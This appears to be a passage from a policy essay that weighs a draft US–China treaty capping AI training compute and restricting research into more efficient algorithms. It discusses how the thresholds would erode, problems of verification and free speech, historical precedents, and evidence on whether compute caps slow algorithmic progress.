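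After that, the limits would have to fall. The draft sets no schedule for lowering them. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower a limit immediately for 30 days, but any longer change would need approval from both the United States and China. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, holding capability constant would mean lowering the ban's threshold to 10²² FLOP in just over four years and shrinking the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to one in two and a half years. At 10-fold a year, both would take less than half as long. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics processor were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

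Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research as well. Their draft covers research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small clusters, and better AI chips. Countries would have to prevent prohibited work and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

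They give three reasons for going this far. Steady algorithmic progress weakens the limits every year. A single invention can weaken them with little warning. They cite the Transformer, whose estimated 7.2-fold gain equals about two years of progress at the average rate. A different approach to AI might also need far less computing than neural networks.

Barnett adds that the loss would be almost impossible to reverse, since people cannot unlearn a method. He cites a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for algorithmic progress and concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. But the 60-fold figure describes how quickly developers catch up with existing models. If a ban stopped the training of stronger models, developers could still distill existing ones but would have no better ones to learn from, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly anyone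 could surpass today's best models.

### Objections

Verification is the most practical difficulty. Algorithms are harder to detect than large clusters, which occupy buildings and draw a lot of electricity, because an algorithm can be a page of mathematics. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organizations and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably just hundreds are critical. But top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue an alternative approach unnoticed. Barnett points out that a government may refuse to open its classified research to inspectors even when it has nothing to hide. Monitoring people will also achieve much less if AI systems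 learn to do the research themselves.

Much of the research also uses too little compute for the limits to affect it. Muon, which developers now use to train very large models, came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which an entry takes about 1/20,000 of the compute at which the draft requires permission.

The officials who set the limits need to know how efficient the best methods are, and they lose that information if researchers stop publishing. The monitored band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is partly meant to keep them informed, but a group that hides a new method is unlikely to use it in front of inspectors. Developers in that band would also have to show their code and data to officials from a rival country, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

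They also concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their precedents include the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Whether that rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech is still unresolved, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could decide. A more encouraging precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But those biologists gave up a short list of experiments, while a ban on making AI training more efficient would cover a large part of machine learning.

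The line between general and applied research is also hard to draw in advance. "Attention Is All You Need" first tested the Transformer on translation, which looks like a permitted application. No one could have known from those results alone that the architecture would become the basis of nearly every general-purpose model.

### Whether limits on computing would slow algorithms anyway

Restricting research would matter less if limits on computing already slowed algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues think they could, because most of the gains in their reconstruction depended on training runs getting larger. Limits on computing, including regulation, could substantially slow progress by ending those gains and by making new methods that depend on scale harder to discover.

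The argument applies to caps such as the proposed treaty's, but not to the European and American laws, which let developers use as much computing as they like.

The evidence for the first half of the argument is reasonably good, although the size of the effect depends on long extrapolations. At the speedrun's rate of about 1.6-fold a year, with model size and training data held roughly fixed, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ after three years. A ban's threshold would take nearly ten years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, compared with just over four at 3-fold a year. Better training data would shorten these times. A cap could therefore last much longer than the usual rates imply, but not for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

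The second half, that discovery needs large experiments, has weaker support. The two scale-dependent advances in the reconstruction both came from training runs that the draft's ban would have allowed. The larger version of the original Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, far below the level that requires permission. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how far researchers can make up for scarce compute conflict, so they don't settle the question.

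These examples can't rule out methods that help only above 10²⁴ FLOP, because few developers had run anything that large before 2023, when the reconstruction ends. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the most important case to check. Gundlach and colleagues think its gains may also depend on scale, but developers have published little about how much compute it needed to work.
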